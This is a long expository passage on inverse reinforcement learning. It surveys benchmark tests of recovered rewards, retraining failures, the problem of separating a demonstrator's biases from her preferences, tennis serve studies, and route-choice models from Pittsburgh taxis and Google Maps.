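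On Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks, Tucker and colleagues' best versions of AIRL nearly matched the expert. On the Atari racing game Enduro, a minimally adapted AIRL scored zero, the same as random play. Their improved versions scored some points, but the expert scored more than 400. The learned policies accelerated and stayed on the road but did not avoid other cars. At the time, reinforcement learning with a known score outperformed people on about 70 per cent of Atari games. Tucker and colleagues tested only the learner trained alongside the reward, so even the Catcher result does not show whether the reward could train a new player.

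### Tests that change one thing at a time

A low score on Enduro doesn't show what went wrong. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built *DERAIL*, a set of tiny tasks that each isolate one difficulty. They ran each method 15 times per task with mostly default settings and scored the resulting policy from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (expert behaviour).

One task, with only four states, has a safe route to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a state worth −100. The 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL did poorly on it, showing the risk-seeking bias described earlier, while the causal version did well.

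Another task revealed a fault that can make bad methods look good. The learner can end the episode early or continue to the time limit. In one version every step gives a reward of 1, so continuing is best, and in the other every step gives a reward of -1, so ending early is best. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation did the opposite. Their programmers had, in effect, built in a preference for long or short episodes. In the usual Hopper task an episode ends when the robot falls, so a bias towards long episodes could easily be mistaken for skill at balancing.

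Freire and colleagues found other large differences between programs that supposedly ran the same algorithm. On a curve-following task, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert and another did worse than random. Behavioural cloning's results also varied widely between tasks, from nearly perfect at ignoring 20 irrelevant inputs to close to random at following the curve and sorting a list.

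One task shows a limit of demonstrations, which cover only the states the expert visits. The expert starts at the root of a small tree and always turns the same way, towards a reward of 2. The learner starts on the branch the expert never visits, where that turn gives a reward of −1 and the other turn gives 1. Methods whose rewards depended on actions did worse than random because they assigned reward to the expert's turn itself, regardless of where it led. A method that learned from comparisons between the learner's own attempts solved the task easily.

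MAGICAL applies the same idea to richer scenes, with eight tasks in which a simulated robot pushes coloured blocks around. For *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues collected human demonstrations of each task from a single starting arrangement, then changed one aspect of the scene at a time. A perfect score is 1.

| Change since the demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
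|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Robot and objects shifted by up to 5% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New block shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New block colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Robot and objects placed at random | 0.14 | 0.22 |

These are averages with a wide spread. Training on several tasks at once did not help much, and for GAIL it roughly halved the score even in the original arrangement. The camera view mattered more, with scores in random arrangements falling to 0.04 and 0.03 when the camera stayed fixed on the workspace instead of following the robot.

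Toyer and colleagues chose tasks whose goals a person could work out from a few demonstrations, so the demonstrations weren't hopelessly ambiguous. However, both methods in the table produce policies, not lasting rewards. The results therefore show how badly copying can fail in a new scene, but not whether a recovered reward would do better.

### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

By 2024, several groups had found that the failure in the point maze was common. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ran a GAIL-based method on 100 expert demonstrations for each of several MuJoCo bodies. They then trained new policies on the final learned rewards, in the same environments as the demonstrations. On the Ant, the new policies ended with a negative return. On the Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving well below the expert's level.

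Their explanation is that newer methods save time at the expense of the reward's quality. The classical methods solve the planning problem in full for every candidate reward, so each candidate has to work for a policy that starts from scratch. An adversarial method only makes a small update to its current policy in each round. By the end, the reward has to correct small mistakes by a competent policy, and it need not remain useful to an untrained one that keeps falling over.

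Sapora and colleagues made three main changes:

- The program trains the reward on the behaviour of all past learners instead of only the latest one.
- It averages five reward networks.
- It occasionally resets the learner to a random policy.

New policies then came much closer to the expert's performance, though training was slow on the Walker and Ant. To speed it up, the researchers searched for a potential-based shaping term that would make the recovered reward easier to learn from. On the Hopper and Humanoid, new policies trained with this term matched or beat the expert. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so the original rewards must have failed partly because they were hard to learn from, rather than because they favoured the wrong behaviour.

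The search ran for 300 generations with 64 candidates each, or 19,200 partial training runs, so it is only practical with a simulator that needs little compute. The shaped rewards also did better than behavioural cloning when the simulator replaced 5 per cent of actions with random ones, and when it changed the lengths of the robots' limbs.

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, studied a simpler case in which they could plot the reward. A point moves on a plane towards a goal in the centre, and four demonstrations approach from different directions. A useful reward would rise steadily towards the goal from everywhere. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four demonstrated paths and low elsewhere. Their method, BC-IRL, updates the learner with the current reward, checks how closely the learner's actions then match the expert's, and adjusts the reward to improve that match.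 BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward centred on the goal. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Learner trained alongside | New policy, same starting points | New policy, new starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Maximum entropy, computed exactly | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

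Guided cost learning's own learner performed best, although the reward it recovered was the worst. The result for exact maximum entropy suggests that approximations in the newer methods don't fully explain the failures. They also depend partly on how long the new policy trains. With three times as much training, a policy using AIRL's reward found the arms of the X and followed them to the goal, finishing 0.08 away. AIRL's reward peaked in nearly the right place but gave little guidance on how to get there.

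Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets within a cube 20 centimetres wide. With targets in a cube 40 centimetres wide, new policies trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 94 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for behavioural cloning. In the widest cube, at 55 centimetres, only about 5 per cent of the space overlapped with the demonstrations, and AIRL lost its advantage. New policies trained on its reward succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for behavioural cloning and 76 per cent for policies trained on BC-IRL's reward.

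*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of retraining failures, though it uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. The researchers trained reward networks on 2,000 simulated judgements about which of two short clips of HalfCheetah was better. The clips came from a learner that trained alongside the reward. When the researchers gave this learner more practice between batches of judgements, its own return rose, but new policies trained on the finished reward earned lower returns.

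They suggest that a well-practised learner supplies mostly clips of good running, so the network sees few examples of the awkward stages between falling over and running, where a new policy has to begin. If so, IRL should be at least as vulnerable, because an expert's demonstrations normally contain no bad running.

The errors were directly visible in a grid of 400 squares. The true reward favoured staying in one half of the grid, so the learner rarely visited the other half, and the network sometimes assigned very high rewards there by accident. Some new policies pursued those rewards and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks reduced the accidental peaks, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original learner. This improvement would not have shown up in the usual measure, the learner's own score, which barely changed.

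In another small grid, McKinney and colleagues found the reverse of the Mirage problem. After 400,000 training steps, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow, but new policies trained on the learned reward did no worse. Some errors in a reward don't affect the best behaviour in a particular environment, and finding them requires both measuring the EPIC distance and testing new policies.

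### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use many of the same bodies and mazes, often with far fewer demonstrations. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) takes its HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant tasks and its expert demonstrations from Ho and Ermon's 2016 work on GAIL, and tests with one or ten demonstrations. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) uses a single demonstration for eight of its nine tasks. It also tests whether its rewards transfer to new dynamics.

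*GRACE* (2025), in which a language model writes the reward as code, directly compares this method with older ones. The first column below shows results for a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL and AIRL had 200 demonstrations, and the GRACE figures are for the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B.

| Body | True reward | GRACE | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
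| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

These tasks leave little room for improvement, except perhaps the Walker. GRACE's rewards had nearly the same effect as the true ones, and the method used about 2,000 language model calls per task. But the code for these benchmarks, including their rewards, has been public for years, so a language model may have partly memorized what a reward for the Ant looks like. That would not help it with a reward that nobody has written down.

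Other recent work tests the learned reward more strictly. *ConTraIRL* (2026) varies both a body's dynamics and its goal. For combinations without full demonstrations, it trains a new policy on the learned reward and measures that policy's return under the true reward. The method still receives a few labelled expert states from each of these combinations.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) produces a reward only at the end, so there is no jointly trained learner to make the reward look better than it is. Policies trained on its rewards got the best or nearly the best results in most of the maze and simulated kitchen tasks. For two harder tasks, including one where a robot hand turns a pen, the test was only whether the reward gave higher scores to good recordings than to bad ones, which is much easier to pass. Mirage would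 also pass it, unless one of the recordings happened to go near its false goal.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on transfer. It uses RecSim, a simulator of recommendation systems, where behaviour normally stays within a narrow range of states. The test removes more and more of the preferred genre from the recommendations, which pushes new policies into states that the demonstrations rarely or never covered. With rewards from either IQ-Learn or GenPQR, policies lost about 17 percentage points of the achievable return for every extra 10 per cent of time they spent in uncovered states. A method that learned many tasks together, assuming that their rewards have low rank, showed no measurable loss.

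These papers don't use the same test, so it is hard to say how much the field has progressed since 2024. Several now report retraining and transfer tests as main results, and some methods pass them. The RecSim result shows that a well-known method can still fail when policies reach states the demonstrations didn't cover.

### Why these tests are easy, and what they are good for

The hand-written rewards are short. HalfCheetah's has two parts, forward speed and a penalty for effort. Toyer and colleagues note that the goal in most MuJoCo tasks is "simply to run forward". In those tasks, almost any learned reward that favours running forwards will produce a high return, even if it is wrong about everything else.

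The experts are also unusually good. They were trained at length on exactly the reward that the method has to find, and they don't get tired, act out of habit or change their minds. In DERAIL, the demonstrations contained as many steps as each method's whole training run. Commuters and bus mechanics don't provide data this consistent and plentiful.

Researchers also make sure that the method receives every input the reward depends on. HalfCheetah's reward depends on its forward speed, but the standard version of the task leaves out some of the information needed to compute it. McKinney and colleagues used a modified version that adds the body's position, so a missing input could not explain a failure to recover the reward. Researchers studying real behaviour can't rule out a missing input in this way.

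Finally, the method's assumptions often happen to be true in these tests. State-only AIRL did best when the true reward depended only on the state, but state-only methods did poorly on a DERAIL task whose reward depended on the action.

Even changing the dynamics may not make a test hard. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used RecSim for its transfer test because ordinary demonstrations already covered the features that mattered in two other standard settings, a grid of four rooms and a motorway simulator. In those settings, plausible changes to the dynamics did not lead policies far enough into unfamiliar states.

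Failure on such tests is therefore more informative than success, and researchers can find the cause because they know the true reward. The damaged ant's return of 130 would mean little if nobody knew that the true reward led to 315. RecSim is small enough for exact planning, so a low return there must come from a bad reward rather than bad training.

When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards that different methods recover from different data, and trusting a result more when several methods reach it. This could expose an error in one method but not an error that all of them share, and most methods in use make similar assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses.

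## What goes wrong when the demonstrator is not the optimiser the method assumes?

Most of the simulated experts in the previous section chose their actions roughly as the methods assumed, but people often don't. They forget things, misjudge risks and put off tasks they care about, and many of these errors are systematic rather than random. An observer who assumes soft-optimal choice will treat a systematic error as information about the reward.

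### A planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong stated this problem in its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. Her policy is p(R), and an observer must infer both R and p from it. They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more data cannot help.

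For any reward whatever, some planner turns it into the observed policy. If the commuter always takes the back road, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best route | A pound matters more than two minutes |
| Does the same thing whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else |
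| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the worst route | The first row's reward with its sign reversed |

The middle three are the *degenerate* pairs, which explain nothing because each merely copies the policy into the planner or the reward. The last pair is more worrying, because a machine that competently pursued the reward in that pair would do the opposite of what she wants.

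Observing the demonstrator in more environments reduces the ambiguity from potential shaping, the main kind when she is modelled correctly, but it need not reduce ambiguity about how she chooses her actions. Someone who picks the worst route under a reversed reward behaves exactly like someone who picks the best route under the original, on any road network. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour makes the machine's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

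### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. That takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
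2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so these are about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.
4. A pair that agrees with human judgements about which actions are mistakes needs information that the policy does not contain, so it is more complex than the degenerate pairs.

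The paper proves the first three steps for any programming language in which these basic operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture, supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's preferences would have to specify how large this effect is for that person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

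The fourth step is the easiest to attack. A person's behaviour presumably comes from a brain that represents some goals and plans for them, however badly. The shortest program for her policy might therefore contain the true planner and reward, and an observer could look for them there instead of comparing the lengths of planner-reward pairs. He would still need a way to recognise which part of the program was the reward. This objection does not affect the third step, which is enough to defeat a method that relies on simplicity alone.

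One could also choose a programming language in which the true pair is very short, but that would amount to supplying the answer. Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited computing power, which would make people rational. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that this approach seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Asking people what they want helps only if the observer assumes that their answers are informative, and the order of the questions can change the answers.

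The most useful reply is that a weak assumption may be enough. Mindermann and Armstrong agree, and hope that with a minimal assumption about the planner and reward, the rest could be inferred from data. They call such assumptions *normative* because they define what counts as approximately rational. People constantly attribute preferences and mistakes to one another and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. Inferring rewards may therefore still be possible, but it requires assumptions that don't come from the behaviour, and the answer may be wrong if those assumptions are wrong.

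### Missing information, biases and long plans

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe how ordinary mistakes in modelling the demonstrator lead to false conclusions about what the demonstrator wants. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours has to conclude that she wanted the walk. If someone keeps forgetting his passwords, a program that monitors his keyboard infers that he likes resetting them. A person who takes a drug known to be useless may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

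Even deciding what counts as an action can go wrong. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, the blow may reveal nothing about what he values, but a program that records it as a choice will treat it as evidence of his values.

Procrastination shows how a bias misleads a standard method. People often discount *hyperbolically*, meaning that a short delay matters much more when it starts now than when it starts in a month. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. A tedious task has a value of −1 on the day she does it and brings a reward of 2.5 the day after. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, but working tomorrow seems worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. The next day she makes the same calculation and waits again. On the last possible day she works, because 0.25 is better than nothing.

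Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer watching Alice, a procrastinator who finishes a task on the last of nine days. One version of the observer assumed that she planned optimally, with an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that Alice cared less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she finally worked, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. Another version allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

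Long plans can also lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes her goal could do better, but a small error in how it represents her planning might push its accuracy below 99 per cent. An observer who chose the more accurate model would then infer the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans concede that details of how she works would reveal the goal, but they point out that language models based on plain word sequences predicted text better than those built on grammatical trees, although linguists had good reasons to believe that sentences have a tree structure.

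The available data make this worse, because websites record either short stretches of many people's behaviour or long stretches of only their online behaviour. The record might include a student's visits to the course notes, but not the exam she was studying for.

### How wrong can the model be?

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, whose work AIhub covers in its article on misspecification, proved theorems about when an observer with the wrong model of the demonstrator will still recover a reward that is good enough for the observer's purpose.

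The most encouraging result is for the model that Ramachandran and Amir use, in which the demonstrator chooses noisily now but expects to choose perfectly later. An observer who only needs a reward whose optimal policy is correct can be wrong about the shape and size of the noise, as long as the demonstrator's most frequent actions in every state are the optimal ones. Plain carelessness usually meets this condition, but Alice's procrastination doesn't, because her most frequent action on the first eight days is the wrong one.

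Even the two standard models of noise differ enough to violate the condition. In the three-route example, a maximum entropy demonstrator who finds all the routes equally good still heads for the fork two times out of three, because it offers two options. An observer who assumes Ramachandran and Amir's model would conclude that the roads beyond the fork are better. If he needs a reward that ranks every policy correctly, and not just one that identifies the best policy, his model can be wrong only about the amount of noise. If he assumes a perfect optimiser, the model has to be exactly right.

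Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are also dangerous. In the left-right trip, the true reward is 1 for turning left, and the demonstrator turns left 73 per cent of the time. Suppose her discount factor is 0.89 but the observer assumes 0.9. A reward of −179 for turning left and 200 for reaching L fits her behaviour exactly, because −179 + 0.9 × 200 = 1. But a machine that plans with her actual discount factor gets −179 + 0.89 × 200 = −1, and turns right. This example needs very large rewards, and a method that penalises them would not return this solution. The theorem covers unrestricted rewards, for which an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor is enough to cause this kind of failure.

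### Learning the biases from data

If assuming the wrong bias is risky, a program could try to learn the planner as well as the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated demonstrators on random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. They used six kinds of demonstrator:

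- an optimal one;
- a hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee temptation;
- a hyperbolic discounter who plans around it;
- a short-sighted one;
- one who underestimates the chance of slipping;
- one who overestimates it.

Each kind also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues modelled the planner with a neural network that can imitate planning. Since behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward, they tried two extra assumptions. In the first case, they gave the program the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 grids, and it learned the planner from those and inferred the rewards for the rest. In the second, they gave it no rewards but started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

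For each group of demonstrators, the table shows the average share of the maximum possible reward that an optimal planner earns when it optimises the inferred reward.

| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumed soft-optimal | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, starting from optimal planning | 87% | 86% | 86% |
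| Learned, with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assumed optimal, with exact planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues were disappointed because the network plans imperfectly. With an optimal demonstrator, exact planning recovered a reward worth 98 per cent of the maximum, compared with 87 per cent for the version of the learning method that was given some rewards. They concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests. Exact planning did well with every demonstrator without noise, including the biased ones, but recovered only about 9 per cent with two of the noisy ones, so ignoring noise did more damage in these tests than ignoring bias.

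The version with no starting assumption illustrates Mindermann and Armstrong's argument. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each version predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. The version with no starting assumption was the most accurate for all twelve demonstrators, although its rewards were nearly worthless. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 26 per cent for exact planning, which was the least accurate but had the best reward. Several actions are often equally good on a grid, which lowers all the accuracy figures. When nobody designed the reward, predicting behaviour is often the only check available, and here it would have favoured the worst reward.

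All the demonstrators were simulated, and each used the same planner on thousands of grids. Shah and colleagues call the use of one planner throughout a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. An observer would also likely struggle to find thousands of human tasks whose true reward he already knows.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A newcomer to the village in the three-route example doesn't yet know how long each road takes. Suppose she tries the three roads equally often on her first 30 trips, then settles into the usual split of 70, 25 and 5 per cent. An observer who pools her first 100 trips would estimate the weight of a minute as −0.30 instead of −0.53, because he mistakes her exploration for indifference. After 1,000 trips his estimate is −0.49, so the error shrinks as he observes more trips.

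In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out when waiting is enough. They first assume only that the learner's average loss per step, compared with the best she could have done, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify her best action by predicting that she prefers whatever she did last, and his total loss is at most slightly greater than hers. But he can't learn how much she likes the other options. Someone who takes the main road every day from the start may find all the roads equally good or strongly dislike the other two, and in both cases she has nothing left to learn.

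The observer can learn more if the demonstrator chooses soft-optimally according to her current estimates and those estimates approach the truth. He can then use the logarithms of her overall choice frequencies, as in the newcomer's case, and his average error shrinks to zero. If she learns at a typical rate, most of his error comes from the limited sample of her choices rather than from her early mistakes. The bound on his error is looser when she takes some action very rarely.

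These are theorems without experiments, and they cover only learners who eventually learn the right behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their soft-optimal learner does not capture the limits of human reasoning. A person who never discovers the faster road would mislead the observer no matter how long the observer watched.

### Demonstrators known to be imperfect

Kim and colleagues' method discards any reward under which a demonstrator's total falls short of the best possible total by more than a stated limit. Their experiments show why this can work better than fitting the most common behaviour. A 20-by-20 grid contains 20 hidden portals that offer shortcuts. Each demonstrator knows about only one portal, so none behaves optimally, but their demonstrations together reveal all 20.

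Kim and colleagues scored each recovered reward by how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible total under that reward, so zero is a perfect score. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, their method's score improved from 0.389 to 0.043, while a maximum entropy method's score improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. Of the 20 demonstrators, 19 walk past any given portal, and the maximum entropy method treats this as evidence that walking past is better.

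They found a similar pattern with a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The reward recovered by their method scored a fully correct answer higher than a slightly faulty one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy reward did so 32 per cent of the time on average, which is worse than chance.

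The limits are another assumption not derived from the data. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the result performs, but someone studying commuters has no true reward to check it against. Their method also uses a policy known to be much worse than the demonstrators' to choose among the remaining rewards.

### Tennis, where the reward is known

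Conversely, an observer who knows the reward can use behaviour to infer what the demonstrator believes. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server cares only about winning the game.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied how servers choose between aiming to the receiver's left, right or body. A good server has to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium every direction must give the same chance of winning the game, since otherwise the server would use the better one more often. They estimated these chances from a public database of matches, allowing them to depend on the score and on the directions of the two previous first serves. For most of the elite players they analysed, the chances were not equal. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game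 against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent by choosing directions better, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. Small gains on each point add up over a game, so a server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 per cent of games instead of 50.

To find out why the players missed these gains, the paper fitted three models, in which the server looks ahead to the end of the serve, the point or the game. The model that looks ahead to the end of the point usually fitted best, and planning that far does almost as well as planning the whole game. According to this model, the players optimise well, but their fitted beliefs about how likely they are to win with each serve are wrong.

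This conclusion is disputed. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates matched the theory very closely. Anderson and colleagues argue that such studies treat each point as a separate game and so miss small differences that matter over a whole game. Picking the best strategy from noisy estimates also exaggerates the possible gains, but Anderson and colleagues still found gains after allowing for this.

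The inference about beliefs also depends on the assumed reward. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database to study how much risk players take on their serves. He assumes that they optimise perfectly, but lets them value how they win:

utility = chance of winning the point + δ × chance of winning it in a rally

He estimates that δ is positive for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so for 76 of them. They serve more cautiously than they would if they cared only about winning, which he interprets as a taste for rallies. He calculates that without this taste they would win 2.4 percentage points more of their matches and expect $33,000 more in prize money at the US Open.

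Klaassen and Magnus studied the same decision in 2009 and described the excess caution as a small inefficiency. A player who overestimates the risk of a double fault would also serve too cautiously. Dupuy supports his reading by citing players who say they want to enjoy themselves, and by noting that top players spend about 90 per cent of their training time on rallies. Mindermann and Armstrong say an observer needs this kind of outside evidence, but players might also practise rallies because rallies are hard to win.

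### Why a richer reward makes this worse

With a simple reward, a bias sometimes shows up as a poor fit. When the reward contained only a fixed value for finishing, the model that assumed Alice was optimal could account for her working on the last day only by assuming a lot of noise, from which the observer might have noticed that something was wrong. If the reward can also depend on the date, that sign disappears, and Alice appears to enjoy resting on the first eight days and working on the ninth. Dupuy's δ has the same effect on a small scale, because a single extra parameter makes an inefficiency look like a preference.

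A neural network can do this for almost any bias. The log-policy reward described earlier fits every demonstrator who gives each action a nonzero probability, whatever produced her choices. So if the reward is unrestricted, demonstrations from a single environment can never disprove the assumption that she is soft-optimal. The error appears only when conditions change. If Alice's deadline moves to the fifth day, a reward for resting on the first eight days predicts that she will rest and miss it, while the hyperbolic model predicts that she will work on the fifth day.

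Watching Alice under both deadlines would rule out that reward, but not the assumption that she is soft-optimal. Suppose the reward for working is always positive and rises quickly from one day to the next. Someone who planned well with this reward would wait for the last day under either deadline, so the reward fits both records. The observer would conclude that Alice prefers to finish late, when she actually keeps putting off work she means to do the next day.

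## What has been learned from the routes that travellers choose?

Route choice suits IRL better than most human behaviour does because the map shows the available actions, each turn leads to a known place, and satellite positioning records what drivers do without anyone asking them. Researchers mostly judge the recovered reward by how well it predicts trips they left out of the fitting.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

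Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy IRL to model drivers. They collected 12 weeks of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted the reward to a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

The reward is a weighted sum of 22 features. Most count the miles driven for each road type, speed limit level and number of lanes, and the others count different kinds of turns. Each model received the start and destination of a withheld trip and predicted the route.

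| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched on at least 90% of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, judged by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Bayesian model with Q*, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The 78.8 per cent is the average share of a trip's distance that the model predicted correctly, not the share of trips it got entirely right. It predicted at least 90 per cent of the distance correctly on only 53 per cent of trips. Picking the fastest route matched 72.4 per cent of the distance, because most reasonable routes between two places share much of the same road.

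Ziebart and colleagues converted the weights into seconds by assuming that drivers travel at 65 miles per hour on interstates. Each additional road segment counts as an extra 1.4 seconds on top of its length, which discourages routes made up of many short streets. This may reflect a preference for simple routes. It may also just be the average delay at a junction, which the fastest-route model ignored because it estimated time only from the speed of each road.

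### What a correct prediction shows

Suppose an observer scores each reward in the three-route example by the share of drivers who took the route that is best under it. The highest possible score is 70 per cent, and any reward that makes the main road best achieves it. If drivers dislike spending time on the road, the main road is best whenever a kilometre of unpaved road is as bad as more than 1.67 extra minutes. The fitted value of 2.3 minutes therefore gets the same score as a value of an hour. The probability that a model gives to the withheld trips can distinguish the two values, because a model with a value of an hour would give the farm track almost no probability, and a quarter of drivers took it.

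The highest possible accuracy in predicting routes on real roads is probably well below 100 per cent too. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the same taxi data, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite an earlier study in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students who drove regularly in the city to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, under six conditions such as rush hour and fresh snow. No route attracted more than eight students under any condition, and only six students chose the same route under all six. Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint both recommended a route that at most two students preferred under any condition.

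Besides valuing time differently, the students disagreed about exploring unfamiliar areas, which nine disliked and eight liked. A reward shared by all drivers has to average these preferences, so it may not describe any individual driver.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of this kind. Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application as of August 2026. The road network has about 200 million states, and the model was fitted to 110 million trips that people made with the app's navigation switched on. The average driving trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments.

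Learning a reward was more practical for Google than copying drivers, because the best turn depends on the destination. A copied policy would have to specify a move for every pair of location and destination, whereas a reward needs only one number for each possible move. An ordinary route-finding program can then use those numbers to plan a trip to any destination.

Potential shaping does little harm here. For example, liking climbs and disliking descents equally would add the same amount to the reward of every route between two places, even if some roads were closed.

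Loops are a bigger problem, because they let routes be endlessly long. Suppose every junction has three exits and every segment has a reward of −1. Each added segment multiplies the number of routes by about 3 and the weight exp(R) of each route by 0.37, so their total weight grows by about 10 per cent. The sum over all routes is then infinite, and the maximum entropy driver never arrives. With a reward of −1.2, each added segment multiplies the total weight by 0.90, and the sum is finite. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, and their training runs became unstable when rewards drifted too close to zero.

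Their own method, receding horizon inverse planning, plans softly only for the next H segments:

1. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best route to the destination from every segment under the current reward.
2. Starting from the values of those routes, the program applies the soft Bellman equation H times.
3. It simulates drivers who set out from points along the demonstrated route, choose softly for H segments and then follow the best route.
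4. It compares the segments they use with those in the demonstration and adjusts the reward.

The method plans the first H road segments of a route in detail and the rest more roughly. When H is zero, it is essentially the maximum margin method. When H is one, it is the Bayesian model with Q*, and when H has no limit, it is maximum entropy. The best value was ten segments, or about a kilometre, at which training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, compares this to the way people plan the next hour in detail and the next five years only roughly.

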